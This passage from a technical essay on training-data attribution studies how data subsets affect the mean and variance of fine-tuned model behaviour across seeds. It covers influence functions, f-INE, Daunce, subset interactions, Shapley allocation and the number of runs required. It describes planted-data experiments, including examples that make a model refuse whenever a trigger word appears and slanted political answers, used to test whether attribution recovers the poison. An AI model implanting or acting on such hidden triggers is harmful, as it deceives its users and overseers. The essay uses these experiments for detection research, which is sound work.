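Mlodozeniec and colleagues first illustrate the difference between the versions using a regression problem with one input and one output. Removing one training point shifted the average prediction at a chosen input more than removing any other point did. Removing a different point shifted the average only modestly but sharply increased the spread of predictions between runs, and this point had the highest Wasserstein influence.

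They then trained a network with about 34,000 weights to predict the strength of concrete from eight measurements, using the public UCI Concrete dataset. They used unrolled differentiation to predict the readouts of models trained on only a fixed part of the data. The readouts of models actually retrained this way were closer to these predictions than to the original models' readouts, both in their means and in Wasserstein distance.

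The image classifier mentioned earlier had about 570,000 weights and was trained to recognize handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Influence functions were used to pick training examples whose removal should reduce the variance, and retraining without those examples did reduce it.

A broader comparison was less favorable to influence functions. Mlodozeniec and colleagues made 20 datasets, each missing a random tenth of the examples, and trained 50 models on each. They ranked the removed parts by their measured effects on the mean and, separately, on the variance. The top tenths of the two rankings overlapped by 8% on the concrete data and 11% on MNIST, while unrelated rankings would overlap by 10% on average. Turning one ranking into the other required moving items by a total of 130 places for concrete and 106 for MNIST, compared with an average of 133 for unrelated rankings. A subset's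 effect on the mean was therefore almost no guide to its effect on the variance, at least on the concrete data.

Part of this disagreement may be noise. For normally distributed readouts, a variance estimated from 50 runs has a standard error of about 20%, and removing a random tenth of the data may change the variance by less than that. But noise alone can't explain it, because it would make the variance ranking unpredictable, and unrolled differentiation did capture the changes in variance. Influence functions fell short in this comparison, even with an exact Hessian. They succeeded on MNIST because the task there was easier, since the examples with the most extreme predicted effects are easier to tell apart than random tenths of the data.

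On a conference poster, Mlodozeniec and colleagues also report that distributional influence was better than single-run influence for choosing which data to drop when training vision transformers, a type of image model. They compared the performance of the resulting models, so this is not evidence that the method reduces the differences between runs.

### The conditions behind the two theorems

Unrolled differentiation is more accurate in these experiments, but influence functions are easier to use on large models. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove two theorems that give conditions under which influence functions can replace unrolled differentiation.

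Their convergence theorem says that the two methods agree after enough training. The reason is visible in the formula for uₜ. On average, each step adds η∇ℓₖ/N to the predicted difference, because a batch contains the example with probability B/N, and the curvature removes ηHu. These amounts balance when Hu = ∇ℓₖ/N, and solving for u gives the influence function. The proof requires that:

- the Hessian and the example's gradient are bounded and change smoothly with the weights;
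- the step sizes shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite;
- the weights and predicted differences remain bounded, and the run approaches a local minimum instead of a saddle point (a point where the loss curves up in some directions and down in others);
- the example's gradient has no component in directions where the loss is flat;
- the curvature in all other directions stays above some positive level;
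- gradient descent that starts close enough to a minimum converges quickly enough.

Even then, the two methods may differ along flat directions, where the unrolled estimate depends on the history of the run. This hardly mattered on the concrete data, because the readout barely responded to movement along them. The correlation between the two sets of predicted changes reached about 90% late in training.

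The other theorem replaces the training process with a Boltzmann distribution, in which the probability of ending at weights θ is proportional to exp(−βL(θ)). As β grows, the distribution concentrates on the weights with the lowest loss. Mlodozeniec and colleagues compare every smooth rule for shifting each model slightly, to find which best turns the distribution with the example into the one without it. They measure the mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify how much one distribution differs from another. They prove that no other rule does better than influence functions for a small enough reduction in the example's weight and in the limit of large β.

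This theorem also assumes smooth losses with bounded derivatives and, except in flat directions, curvature bounded away from zero at the best solutions. The loss on the removed example must also be the same at all of the best solutions, and this restriction matters most for variance. If some of them fit the example well and others fit it badly, removing it could shift runs toward a different group of solutions. The theorem therefore excludes one way a subset could control the spread between runs.

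### Fine-tuned language models, early stopping and clusters

Fine-tuning usually breaks the conditions of the convergence theorem. A run stops after a limited number of steps, so the sum of its step sizes is finite. It also typically uses an optimizer with memory, such as Adam, and shuffles the data instead of drawing each batch independently. Stopping early is the more serious problem for influence functions, because they describe how a minimum moves when the run never reached that minimum. Unrolled differentiation avoids this problem in principle, but the evidence that it predicts changes in variance comes from networks thousands of times smaller than current language models.

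*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* describes itself as the first work to scale distributional methods to large language models. However, its method is local. It studies variations around one trained model, which may not resemble the differences between separately trained models. *Under the Influence* (2026), which evaluates influence functions on GPT-2-style models, used a single seed for training and attribution to save computation, though it notes that the scores are sensitive to randomness in training. A single run may be enough to roughly estimate a mean effect, but not a variance effect, which requires a covariance across runs.

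Influence functions fail most clearly when runs form separate clusters of outcomes. Suppose half the runs answer 10% of harmful requests and half answer 50%, and removing a subset would bring every run down to 10%. The variance would fall from 400 squared percentage points to zero. Influence functions can estimate shifts within a run's cluster, but they miss a jump to the other cluster. If small changes in the weights hardly affect the readout in either cluster, they predict almost no shift for any run and therefore almost no change in the variance.

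Unrolled differentiation can fail in the opposite way. When a run passes close to the boundary between clusters, small differences grow at every step, and the formula may predict a shift of hundreds of percentage points, but a real run would end in the other cluster, 40 points away. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reports two-cluster outcomes and attributes them to the training runs rather than the choice of test items. If a plot of the runs shows clusters, retraining is the safer way to measure a subset's effect.

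### How much influence scores change with the seed

The variance formula depends on shifts that differ between runs, so a developer needs to know whether those differences are real. An example's influence score can depend heavily on the order of the training data. *f-INE* trained a small network on part of MNIST with two data orders that were identical except that two images of the same class were swapped. One of these images scored high for influence when it came early in training and much lower when it came later. Across several shuffles, three common attribution methods also disagreed considerably about which examples were most influential.

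Scores for groups of examples are somewhat more stable than scores for single examples. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) compared rankings across seeds and checkpoints for tabular-data models that learn from synthetic training tasks. Grouping the tasks by the mechanism that generated them raised a stability score from 0.85 to 0.91 for influence functions. The score rose from 0.80 to 0.84 for TracIn, which adds up the similarity between training and test gradients at saved checkpoints, and from 0.78 to 0.84 for TRAK, which compresses gradients by random projection.

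The source of randomness matters too. In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, topic-level patterns were highly consistent when only the initial weights changed and varied somewhat more when the data order changed. One 410-million-parameter run was an exception, but its loss had spiked during training and it performed poorly. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports highly consistent rankings across seeds when it traces a model's internal components to training data. It describes the seeds as changing incidental randomness in the pipeline, but this may not include randomness from training the model itself.

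Stable rankings don't rule out variance effects. A subset could be the most influential in every run and still raise the readout by 2 points in one and by 8 in another. Unstable scores, meanwhile, may reflect errors in the estimates rather than differences in the subset's effect. A developer can measure how much the estimates vary by repeating the attribution several times on one finished model, for instance with new random projections or a new sample of the data. Any variation between these repeats comes from the estimation, and the developer can subtract its variance from Var(I). This doesn't remove systematic errors, which only a comparison with retrained models would reveal.

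### Testing whether runs with and without a subset can be told apart

*f-INE* handles training randomness with a hypothesis test, in which a developer sees the readout of one run and has to decide whether its training data included a given subset. The subset has a reliable influence if the developer can decide easily, but removing it would make no noticeable difference if the developer can do no better than guess.

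No single ranking of training examples suits every purpose. Suppose that removing example A raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points in every run, while removing example B raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs and otherwise does nothing. Both removals raise mean accuracy by 0.1 points. A developer who will train only once should remove A, because the gain is certain, but one who will train 20 models and keep the best should remove B, because there is an 88% chance that at least one model gains a full point. Removing A leaves the variance unchanged, while removing B adds 0.09 squared percentage points if its gains are independent of other variation between runs.

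To compare such cases, *f-INE* uses a trade-off curve. For any decision rule, let α be the chance of wrongly deciding that the subset was absent and β the chance of wrongly deciding that it was present. The curve gives the lowest possible β for each α. The curves for two subsets can cross, in which case neither subset is more influential at every α.

The paper restores a single ranking with an argument similar to the central limit theorem. Training consists of many similar steps, and as their number grows, the trade-off curve approaches the one for two normal distributions with the same variance. One number then describes the whole curve:

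μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. The score μ is the distance between the two distributions in standard deviations, with a sign for the direction of the influence. At μ = 0 the two cases are indistinguishable. At μ = 1, a threshold halfway between the distributions gives the wrong answer 31% of the time.

Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of runs with and without the subset. The algorithm in *f-INE* instead collects its data from checkpoints of one run. At each checkpoint, it measures the similarity between the gradient on a test example and the average gradient of a random batch, once for a batch that includes the subset and once for a batch that doesn't. This similarity approximates how much training on the batch would reduce the test loss. To remove trends over training, the algorithm subtracts the same similarity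 computed for an auxiliary model. It then tries many thresholds for separating the two sets of similarities, converts the error rates at each threshold into a value of μ, and keeps the one with the largest magnitude.

Choosing the largest value can exaggerate the influence. With 100 checkpoints, if one similarity exceeds the threshold in one set and five exceed it in the other, μ is about 0.68, even though a difference of four similarities could easily be due to chance. A developer could calibrate the score by calculating it for random subsets of the same size.

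In the main test on a language model, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on LIMA, a general instruction dataset to which they had added 50 instructions with subtly negative answers about Joe Biden and 50 about abortion. Negative responses increased by 40% for Biden and 60% for abortion, although the test had only ten questions on each. The 20% of examples that *f-INE* ranked highest for Biden included more than 60% of the planted ones, compared with 44% for LESS, which averages gradient similarities over checkpoints. Relative to their average, the scores from *f-INE* also varied 64% less than those from LESS over three training runs on the full dataset.

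The gain over LESS seems to come from examples that matter only at a few checkpoints. *f-INE* gave one planted story about Biden's childhood a score of 2.64, while LESS gave it 0.04, because the story's gradients were very similar to those of the test questions at some checkpoints but not on average. In a simpler test, finding mislabeled digits, *f-INE* performed almost the same as TracIn.

None of this measures a variance effect. A subset that shifts every run by the same amount can have a very high μ without changing the variance, and a subset can change the variance without shifting the mean. For example, if readouts were normally distributed with the values from the five-run example, a mean of 16 and a variance of 34 with the subset or 8.5 without it, they would exceed 25 in about 6% of runs with the subset and 0.1% of runs without it. The full trade-off curve would reflect this difference,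 but no value of μ describes that curve correctly, because μ assumes equal variances. The one-run algorithm also observes variation between checkpoints, not between seeds. μ measures reliable influence, and a developer could use it to check whether an apparent mean effect is likely to recur in another run.

### Covariances across perturbed models

*Daunce* (Pan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) also uses variation between models, but it estimates the influence of training examples on test examples, not their effects on variance. It makes K copies of one trained model and continues training each copy on a random part of the data, with a small random push for or against every example in that part. The influence of a training example on a test example is the covariance of their losses across the K copies.

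This works because the random pushes explore the same curvature that appears in the influence function. Each copy's weights differ from the original by H⁻¹ times a random combination of the examples' gradients. Averaged over many copies, the covariance matrix of the weights is proportional to H⁻¹/N. The covariance between the losses on examples i and j is then proportional to

(1/N) ∇ℓᵢ · H⁻¹∇ℓⱼ,

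which is the influence function with the test loss as the readout. The method never has to calculate the Hessian.

Pan and colleagues tested their method by removing the training examples it ranked as most influential and measuring how far performance fell. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 mathematics examples and removed between 500 and 3,000 of them. Accuracy fell further than when they removed the examples chosen by LoGra, a method that compresses gradients. With Llama-3.1-8B and 20,000 instruction-following examples, their method did slightly worse than LoGra when they removed 5,000 examples and clearly better when they removed more.

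A simplified version requires only fine-tuning a model and reading its losses, so it also works on models whose weights are private. Pan and colleagues fine-tuned several GPT models on 5,000 questions, including 500 planted to train the models to refuse whenever a certain word appeared. For test questions that triggered this refusal, the highest-ranked training examples consistently included the planted ones.

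More copies improve the estimates only up to a point. In an image classification test, the linear datamodeling score, which measures how well a method ranks mean effects, leveled off near 0.16. On the curve that Pan and colleagues fitted, the score reaches 90% of that level with about 27 copies.

The copies all come from one trained model and differ because they were deliberately perturbed. Their covariance therefore estimates ordinary influence near that model, but not how the influence would differ under another seed. To estimate a variance effect, a developer would have to repeat the procedure for several independently seeded runs, convert the results into a shift I for each run and apply the covariance formula. Ten runs with 27 copies each would take 270 further rounds of training, compared with 200 for retraining without each of 20 subsets, although rounds that continue from a finished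 model may be shorter. The developer would also have to use covariances and calibrate their scale, because the variance formula requires the size of the shift, which correlations discard. Pan and colleagues used correlations in their main experiments because these ranked examples slightly better.

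## Interactions between subsets

The effects of two subsets on a readout do not always add up. If Y is the average readout over seeds, the interaction between subsets A and B is

Y(both) − Y(only A) − Y(only B) + Y(neither),

with the rest of the training data present in all four cases. It is zero when removing both subsets changes the average by the sum of the two separate changes.

### Redundancy, amplification and cancellation

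Suppose two vendors supply similar refusal examples. A fine-tuned model answers 10% of harmful requests with both vendors' data, 11% with either vendor's data alone and 30% with neither. The two subsets are redundant, because either alone lowers the rate nearly as much as both together. Redundancy is one reason a behavior can persist after some of the data that produced it is removed. Removing one vendor's examples raises the rate by 1 point. If the effects were additive, removing both would raise it by 2 points, but it rises by 20. The interaction is 10 − 11 − 11 + 30 = 18 points. It is the same when the developer starts with neither subset and adds them. Each alone lowers the rate by 19 points, so additive effects would lower it by 38, but adding both lowers it by only 20.

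Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, analyzed such effects in linear regression, where the result of removing data has an exact formula. They use "amplification" for a group whose removal has a much larger effect than the separate removals of its members add up to. Identical copies of an example always behave this way. If there are c copies with leverage h, removing all of them has

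c(1 − h)/(1 − ch)

times the effect of removing one. Leverage, a number between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the model's fit at an example depends on that example. When the model is just the average of ten numbers, each has a leverage of 0.1. If the average is 5 and two of the numbers are 14, removing one of them lowers the average by 1, but removing both lowers it by 2.25. With five copies that each have a leverage of 0.18, removing all of them has 41 times the effect of removing one.

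Cancellation occurs when removing a group has less effect than removing only part of it. For example, a straight line fitted to five points at horizontal positions −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, with heights 10, 0, 0, 0 and 10, is flat at a height of 4. Removing the left point lowers the line's height at position 0.5 by 1.5, and removing the right point lowers it by 4.5, but removing both lowers it by only 4. Without the right point, the line slopes down so steeply that its height at 0.5 is −0.5, and removing the left point as well raises it to 0.

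Hu and colleagues proved that cancellation and amplification can each mislead a search that ranks examples by their individual effects and removes the top few, even when those effects are exact. Re-estimating the effects after each removal helps with cancellation, and in their experiments it found more influential groups for regression, classification and a small neural network. It doesn't solve amplification. In the vendor example, neither subset looks important at first, so the search may never find the pair. Hu and colleagues also questioned the linear datamodeling score, because it tests a sum of individual scores and may favor methods that fit the additive assumption.

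### Estimating interactions from gradients

Ordinary influence functions add up the estimates for individual examples, so they always predict an interaction of zero. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for the curvature of the readout. Let d be the predicted shift in the weights θ when a group is removed. The readout m then changes by approximately

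∇m · d + ½ d · H_m d,

where H_m is the matrix of the readout's second derivatives. For two subsets, d = d_A + d_B. Subtracting the separate predictions for A and B leaves

interaction = d_A · H_m d_B.

Heo and colleagues write this in terms of pairs of examples. If uᵢ = H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ is the unscaled weight shift for example i, the pairwise term is κ(i, j) = uᵢ · H_m uⱼ. Summing κ over all pairs with one example from each subset and dividing by N² gives the interaction above.

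Suppose a model has one weight, θ = 5, and the readout is a test loss of (θ − 3)², which equals 4. Removing either subset alone lowers the weight by 1 and the loss by 3. Removing both lowers the weight to 3 and the loss to 0, so the loss falls by 4 instead of 6, the sum of the separate effects. The second derivative of the loss is 2, so the formula gives an interaction of (−1) × 2 × (−1) = 2, which matches the difference.

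When the readout is a loss that curves upward in every direction, κ is positive for examples that shift the weights in similar directions. A positive κ means the loss ends up higher than the separate estimates predict, whether the developer removes the pair or adds it, because adding reverses both shifts and leaves their product unchanged. So removing many similar harmful examples helps less than expected, and so does adding many similar helpful ones. For logistic regression, Heo and colleagues proved that κ is positive for two similar examples with the same label and negative if their labels differ. Similar examples with different labels are more useful together because they mark the boundary between the classes.

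The sign of the interaction is less predictable for a safety readout. The probability of refusal, for instance, tends to curve upward when it is low and downward when it is high. Two subsets that both encourage refusals may therefore reinforce each other in a model that rarely refuses but be redundant in one that usually refuses.

To test the method, Heo and colleagues removed groups of similar examples, retrained the models and compared the changes in test loss with the predictions. They used six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression on handwritten digits to a nine-layer image classifier, and removed 50 groups for each, most containing 400 examples. In all six cases, their estimates had the highest rank correlation with the retraining results, exceeding that of ordinary influence by up to 0.67. But they chose groups of similar examples because additive estimates do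 badly on them, so the gain may be smaller for a subset that mixes many kinds of example.

They also used κ to choose fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B. For each of seven tests, they picked 13,534 examples from a pool of about 270,000, adding one at a time and penalizing candidates that overlapped with earlier choices. The average score was 66.9, compared with 63.0 for random selection and 57.3 for the same method without the interaction term. The versions with and without the term used the same gradients, so the term accounts for the gap between their scores. In smaller experiments on images, the version without it picked examples from only a few classes.

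These results are about averages, but the standard deviations over five seeds hint at an effect on variance. They were larger without the interaction term on six of the seven tests. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, the standard deviation was 1.99 points without the term and 0.34 with it. Averaged over the seven tests on a log scale, the variance was about 3.6 times as high without the term, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.5 to 8 if the scores are normally distributed. The selections made with and without the term differ in too many ways to show which examples were responsible.

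An older method, from *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019), addresses a different source of interaction by refining the predicted shift in the weights while leaving the readout linear. It divides the ordinary estimate by 1 − p, where p is the share of data removed, and adds a correction for any difference in curvature between the group and the whole dataset. In the example with ten numbers, ordinary influence predicts that removing both 14s lowers the average by 1.8. Dividing by 0.8 gives the correct answer, 2.25. The method of Heo and colleagues would still predict 1.8, because the readout in this example is the weight itself and so has no curvature.

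The older method, however, has performed poorly on neural networks. Basu and colleagues found clear improvements for logistic regression, especially for large groups and groups from a single class. For a small neural network, neither their estimates nor the ordinary ones correlated significantly with the results of retraining. When Heo and colleagues added this correction to their own estimates, the results hardly changed or became much worse. They suggest that in neural networks the final weights may not change smoothly as a group's weight in the training loss changes, which would make a second-order expansion of the weights unreliable.

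### Why variances interact even when influences add up

Two subsets can have no interaction in any run and still interact in their effects on the variance. Let m be a run's readout on the full data, and let I_A and I_B be the changes in that run from removing A and B. Suppose that removing both changes the readout by exactly I_A + I_B in every run. By the earlier formula, removing A alone changes the variance by ΔV_A = Var(I_A) + 2 Cov(m, I_A), and ΔV_B has the same form. Expanding Var(m + I_A + I_B) and subtracting Var(m) gives the effect of removing both:

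ΔV_AB = ΔV_A + ΔV_B + 2 Cov(I_A, I_B).

The last term is the interaction. The same arithmetic applies to investment portfolios, where the risk of two holdings depends on how their returns move together. *Portfolio risk allocation through Shapley value* (2021) states the identity for groups of assets.

In the earlier example with five runs, removing a subset lowered the variance by 25.5, from 34 to 8.5. Suppose a second subset has the same effect as the first in each run. Removing it alone also lowers the variance by 25.5. The two separate reductions add up to 51, which is impossible because the original variance is only 34. Removing both subsets brings every run to 16 and lowers the variance by 34. The difference between 51 and 34 is 17, which is twice the covariance of the two subsets' shifts (8.5).

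If the second subset's shifts had the opposite signs, removing it alone would raise the variance by 42.5, but removing both would leave every run unchanged. The first subset would appear to destabilize training and the second to stabilize it, although the two only cancel each other out.

Positive covariances seem likely for related subsets, because the same feature of a run, such as its initialization, could determine how strongly it responds to both. A developer who already has influence estimates for each run can calculate the covariance for every pair of subsets without further training. However, estimates from the same run usually share an approximate Hessian, and an error in that Hessian can shift the estimates for both subsets together and create a false covariance.

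When the effects within a run don't add up either, let J be that run's own interaction, so that removing both subsets changes the readout by I_A + I_B + J. The variance interaction then gains two more terms:

2 Cov(I_A, I_B) + Var(J) + 2 Cov(m + I_A + I_B, J).

Calculating κ separately for each run would estimate J, but Heo and colleagues tested κ only as a predictor of retraining effects, not of how those effects vary with the seed.

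### Double counting in the code-and-refusals example

In the earlier example, the variance was 36 with both code and refusal examples and 9 in each of the other three cells. Removing either subset alone lowers the variance by 27, so separate experiments would attribute a total of 54 to the two subsets. That is more than the entire variance, and removing both subsets lowers it by only 27.

In the log-variance model, the interaction coefficient multiplies the product of the two subsets' settings, which is +1 when both are present or both are absent and −1 otherwise:

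γ̂_interaction = (3.58 − 2.20 − 2.20 + 2.20)/4 ≈ 0.35.

The interaction coefficient is 0.35, the same as the coefficient for each subset on its own. When refusals are present, the code and interaction coefficients add up, so adding code raises the log variance by 2 × (0.35 + 0.35), or about 1.39. The two coefficients cancel when refusals are absent, so adding code leaves the log variance unchanged. The interaction coefficient has the same standard error as the others, so 40 runs would not be enough to establish that the interaction exists.

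Even if the variances were known exactly, they would not identify the cause. The two subsets might conflict, for example if some code examples comply with requests that resemble those in the refusal examples. The conflict might then resolve differently in each run, and neither subset would have any effect without the other. But the same four variances can arise without a conflict, if the effects are additive in every run and the covariance of I_code and I_refusals is 13.5. In that case, each subset alone would change the results of individual runs but happen to leave the variance at 9.

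Runs that share a seed across all four datasets can distinguish these explanations. For each seed, the developer calculates the interaction from the four readouts. If it stays near zero, the effects are additive. If it varies widely between seeds, and more than it does for random subsets of the same size, a conflict is more plausible.

### Dividing a joint effect between subsets

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain or loss, avoids double counting by averaging each subset's effect over the possible orders of removal. If the developer removes code first, code gets credit for a fall of 27. If the developer removes refusals first, removing code changes nothing, so code gets 0. The average for code is 13.5, and refusals also get 13.5, so the shares add up to 27.

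*Variance Allocation and Shapley Value* (Colini-Baldeschi, Scarsini and Vaccari, 2016) gives a formula for contributions that add up to the total within each run. A contribution's share is its covariance with the total, so each covariance between two contributions is divided equally between them. In the five-run example with two identical subsets, each gets 17 of the 34. A share can also be negative. If one contribution has a variance of 1 and a second is always −2 times the first, the total has a variance of 1. The first contribution's share is −1, because it offsets part of the second, and the second's share is 2.

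Their formula also leaves the other contributions' shares of the variance unchanged when some contributions are merged. Shares of the standard deviation can change, as when three independent contributions have variances of 1, 4 and 9. Merging the last two raises the first one's share of the standard deviation from 0.45 to 0.57, out of a total of 3.74. Since the boundaries between subsets are often arbitrary, a developer who wants shares should divide the variance rather than the standard deviation.

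For a conflict, though, even the variance shares depend on those boundaries. Suppose the code examples come from two vendors, and either vendor's code is enough to cause the full conflict with refusals. If each vendor is a separate subset, the Shapley value gives refusals 18 and each vendor 4.5. Refusals had a share of 13.5 when the same code examples were a single subset.

The equal split is also a poor guide to action, because no removal in the example lowers the variance by 13.5. Removing either subset lowers it by 27, and then removing the other has no further effect on it. The rule gives equal shares because the two subsets have interchangeable effects on the variance, whatever the mechanism. A developer choosing between them would have to consider other effects of removal, such as whether the model still refuses harmful requests without the refusal examples. It might be better to keep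 both subsets and rewrite the examples that contradict each other.

Epidemiology offers an alternative, which is to credit the interaction itself. *Attributing Effects to Interactions* (VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2014) does this for the joint effect of two exposures on disease risk. Applied to variances, with a dataset containing neither subset as the starting point, this approach attributes 0 to code, 0 to refusals and 27 to the combination. This describes a conflict better than two equal shares do, but it still depends on the starting point. From the full dataset, removing either subset alone has an effect of −27, and the interaction is +27.

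### Choosing a scale for the interaction

Two subsets can interact on the variance scale but not on the log scale, or the reverse. There is no interaction on the variance scale if their effects on the variance add, and none on the log scale if those effects multiply. The table shows three possible sets of variances.

| Neither | Code only | Refusals only | Both | Interaction in variance | Interaction as a ratio |
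|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 18 | 27 | 36 | 0 (none) | 0.67 |
| 9 | 18 | 18 | 36 | 9 | 1 (none) |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 36 | 27 | 4 |

The ratio is the variance with both subsets times the variance with neither, divided by the product of the other two.

*A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) shows that the two scales can even disagree about the direction of an interaction. In one study, the risk of lung cancer was 0.11% for people who neither smoked nor had been exposed to asbestos, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. The joint effect was larger than the sum of the separate effects but smaller than their product. If both factors have an effect by themselves, they must interact on at least one of the two scales, so we learn little from merely finding an interaction. In the code-and-refusals example (last row of the table), however, neither subset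 changes the variance alone, so no rescaling of the variances can remove the interaction. Measuring the readout itself in log odds could still remove or reverse it, because that changes the variances being compared.

The variance scale suits decisions about what to remove, since it shows how much each removal would reduce the variance, in squared points, in each setting. It also suits subsets that act independently, whereas the log scale suits subsets that amplify or damp existing differences between runs by a constant factor. The log scale is the default in the earlier regression, so analysts can easily use it without considering the choice. VanderWeele and Knol cite a review of 75 epidemiological studies in which only one reported an interaction on the additive scale, probably because standard software reports the multiplicative one. They recommend reporting interactions on both scales,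 along with the original figures for all four groups. For training data, that means publishing the variance and number of runs in each cell.

### Interactions among three or more subsets

Five subsets have ten possible two-way interactions and another 16 that involve three or more subsets. Experimenters usually assume that these 16 are negligible and use their estimated sizes to gauge the noise. ReliaSoft's *Experiment Design and Analysis Reference* calls this assumption the sparsity-of-effects principle, which holds that most outcomes depend mainly on a few single factors and low-order interactions.

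Fractional designs rely on the same assumption. A design that runs only the 16 of 32 combinations with an odd number of subsets present cannot distinguish a two-way interaction from the three-way interaction of the other three subsets (see the alias table in *Fractional factorial designs*). An apparent conflict between code and refusals could therefore be an interaction among the other three.

Smaller fractions carry a more serious risk, because they can confuse the effect of a single subset with an interaction between two others. *Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) describes a floor wax experiment that tested five ingredients with eight of the 32 possible combinations. The design confuses the effect of every ingredient with at least one two-way interaction. If a developer used it for training data, with code and refusals in the positions of the second and third ingredients, the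 coefficient of 0.35 for the interaction between code and refusals would be added to the estimate for the fourth subset. That subset would seem to double the variance even if it had no effect. Repeating the eight combinations with every included subset left out and every omitted subset included would separate the effects of single subsets from the two-way interactions.

The sparsity assumption fails when several subsets are redundant. Suppose refusal examples from any one of five vendors are enough to keep the variance at 9, and removing all five vendors' examples raises it to 36. In the full design, 31 of the 32 combinations have the same variance, and the coefficients for single subsets and interactions all have the same size, about 0.04. Using the high-order interactions to estimate the noise would make the effects of single subsets look like noise too. The half of the design that includes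 an odd number of subsets in each combination would not detect this redundancy at all, because it never leaves out all five.

Thresholds can cause a similar problem, for example if runs become unstable only when three kinds of example are present together. A developer who suspects either pattern should include the combinations with all the subsets and with none of them, however much of the full design they can run. Twenty subsets form 190 pairs, which is too many to retrain for each one. The covariances between influence estimates can help choose a few pairs for a full four-cell comparison, but they will miss redundant subsets whose individual estimates are close to zero in every run. A better way to find those is to group subsets with similar content and remove each group as a whole.

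## How many runs are needed

Three to five seeds can show that fine-tuning runs differ, but they can rarely show that one dataset causes more variance than another. The number of runs a developer needs depends mainly on the smallest change in variance worth detecting. The simplest calculations assume that readouts are normally distributed and that evaluation adds no noise. Most departures from those assumptions increase the number of runs needed.

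### The uncertainty of one standard deviation

Suppose five runs on the same data have a standard deviation s of 3 points. The standard deviation over all possible seeds, σ, could be quite different. As the University of Saskatchewan's *Confidence Intervals* explains, if someone keeps drawing samples of size n from a normal population, the quantity

(n − 1)s²/σ²

follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For five runs, the middle 95% of that distribution lies between 0.484 and 11.14. Setting 4s²/σ² equal to each limit and solving for σ gives the interval

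s√(4/11.14) = 0.60s to s√(4/0.484) = 2.87s.

| Runs | 95% interval, as a multiple of the estimate | If the estimate is 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.28 | 1.6 to 18.9 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.87 | 1.8 to 8.6 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.83 | 2.1 to 5.5 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.46 | 2.3 to 4.4 |
| 50 | 0.84 to 1.25 | 2.5 to 3.7 |

Small samples also tend to make training look steadier than it is. The sample variance falls below the true variance 59% of the time with five runs and 63% with three.

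*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* used three seeds per model and notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive. With three seeds, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation is 12 times the lower limit. Fraser and colleagues used five seeds, which reduces that factor to about five. They plotted the range from the lowest to the highest score, which is hard to compare across studies because it tends to widen as runs are added. For normally distributed scores, the range averages 2.3 standard deviations with five runs and 3.7 with twenty.

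In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech-recognition system, built on a two-billion-parameter language model, with six seeds and measured how unequal its error rates were across groups of speakers. From the spread of that measure across runs, they calculated that one comparison would need 94 seeds per system, but they warn that their figures are accurate "only to an order of magnitude". By the chi-squared calculation, six runs are compatible with a requirement of anywhere from about 30 to 500 seeds for that comparison.

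Developers also can't assume that the number of runs needed in one setting applies to another. Roughly doubling the training data and making it more varied reduced the number of seeds needed for one fairness measure from five to one. The readout mattered even more. Across the six seeds, the overall error rate spanned 0.04 points on held-out speech from the training corpus but 8.57 points on speech from another corpus. A developer therefore has to estimate the spread on the safety readout itself.

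*Sequential Bootstrap for Out-of-Bag Error Estimation* (2025) compares results from three seeds with results from 100. It studies bagging, which combines many models trained on resampled data, rather than language models. Several patterns that appeared with three seeds vanished or reversed with all 100. In one case, the result from a single seed slightly favored the new method, but the combined results from all 100 clearly went against it (p = 0.0005).

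Fewer runs may be enough to test only whether the spread exceeds a limit. In an example from the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, a supplier claims a standard deviation of at most 10, but a sample of ten wafers has a standard deviation of 13.97. The test statistic is 9 × 1.397² = 17.56, just above the critical value of 16.92. With ten runs, the test therefore rejects such a claim only if their standard deviation is at least 37% over the limit.

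### Comparing two datasets

To find out whether removing a subset changes the variance, the developer trains n runs on each of two datasets and compares log s₁² with log s₂². Each has a variance of about 2/(n − 1), so their difference has a variance of about 4/(n − 1). For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the true difference has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. If R is the true ratio of the variances, this requires

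n = 1 + 4 × 2.80²/(log R)².

For averages, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) uses the standard formula n = 2 × 2.80²/d² for a shift of d standard deviations. In its repeated tests of AI agents, the median standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points, so detecting a one-point improvement would take 36 runs per agent.

| Change to detect | Runs per dataset, by formula | Exact |
|---|---|---|
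| Standard deviation doubles (R = 4) | 18 | 19 |
| Variance doubles (R = 2) | 67 | 68 |
| Variance rises by half (R = 1.5) | 192 | 193 |
| Average shifts by one standard deviation | 16 | 17 |
| Average shifts by half a standard deviation | 63 | 64 |

The exact numbers of runs needed to compare variances come from the F-test, which reaches 80% power when the product of the 97.5th and 80th percentiles of the F distribution equals R, the ratio of the two variances. Halving the variance is as hard to detect as doubling it.

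An example from NIST provides another check on the formula. In it, a one-sided test must have a 99% chance of detecting that a variance is 1.55 times a known value. The exact calculation gives 170 measurements, and the single-sample version of the formula gives 166.

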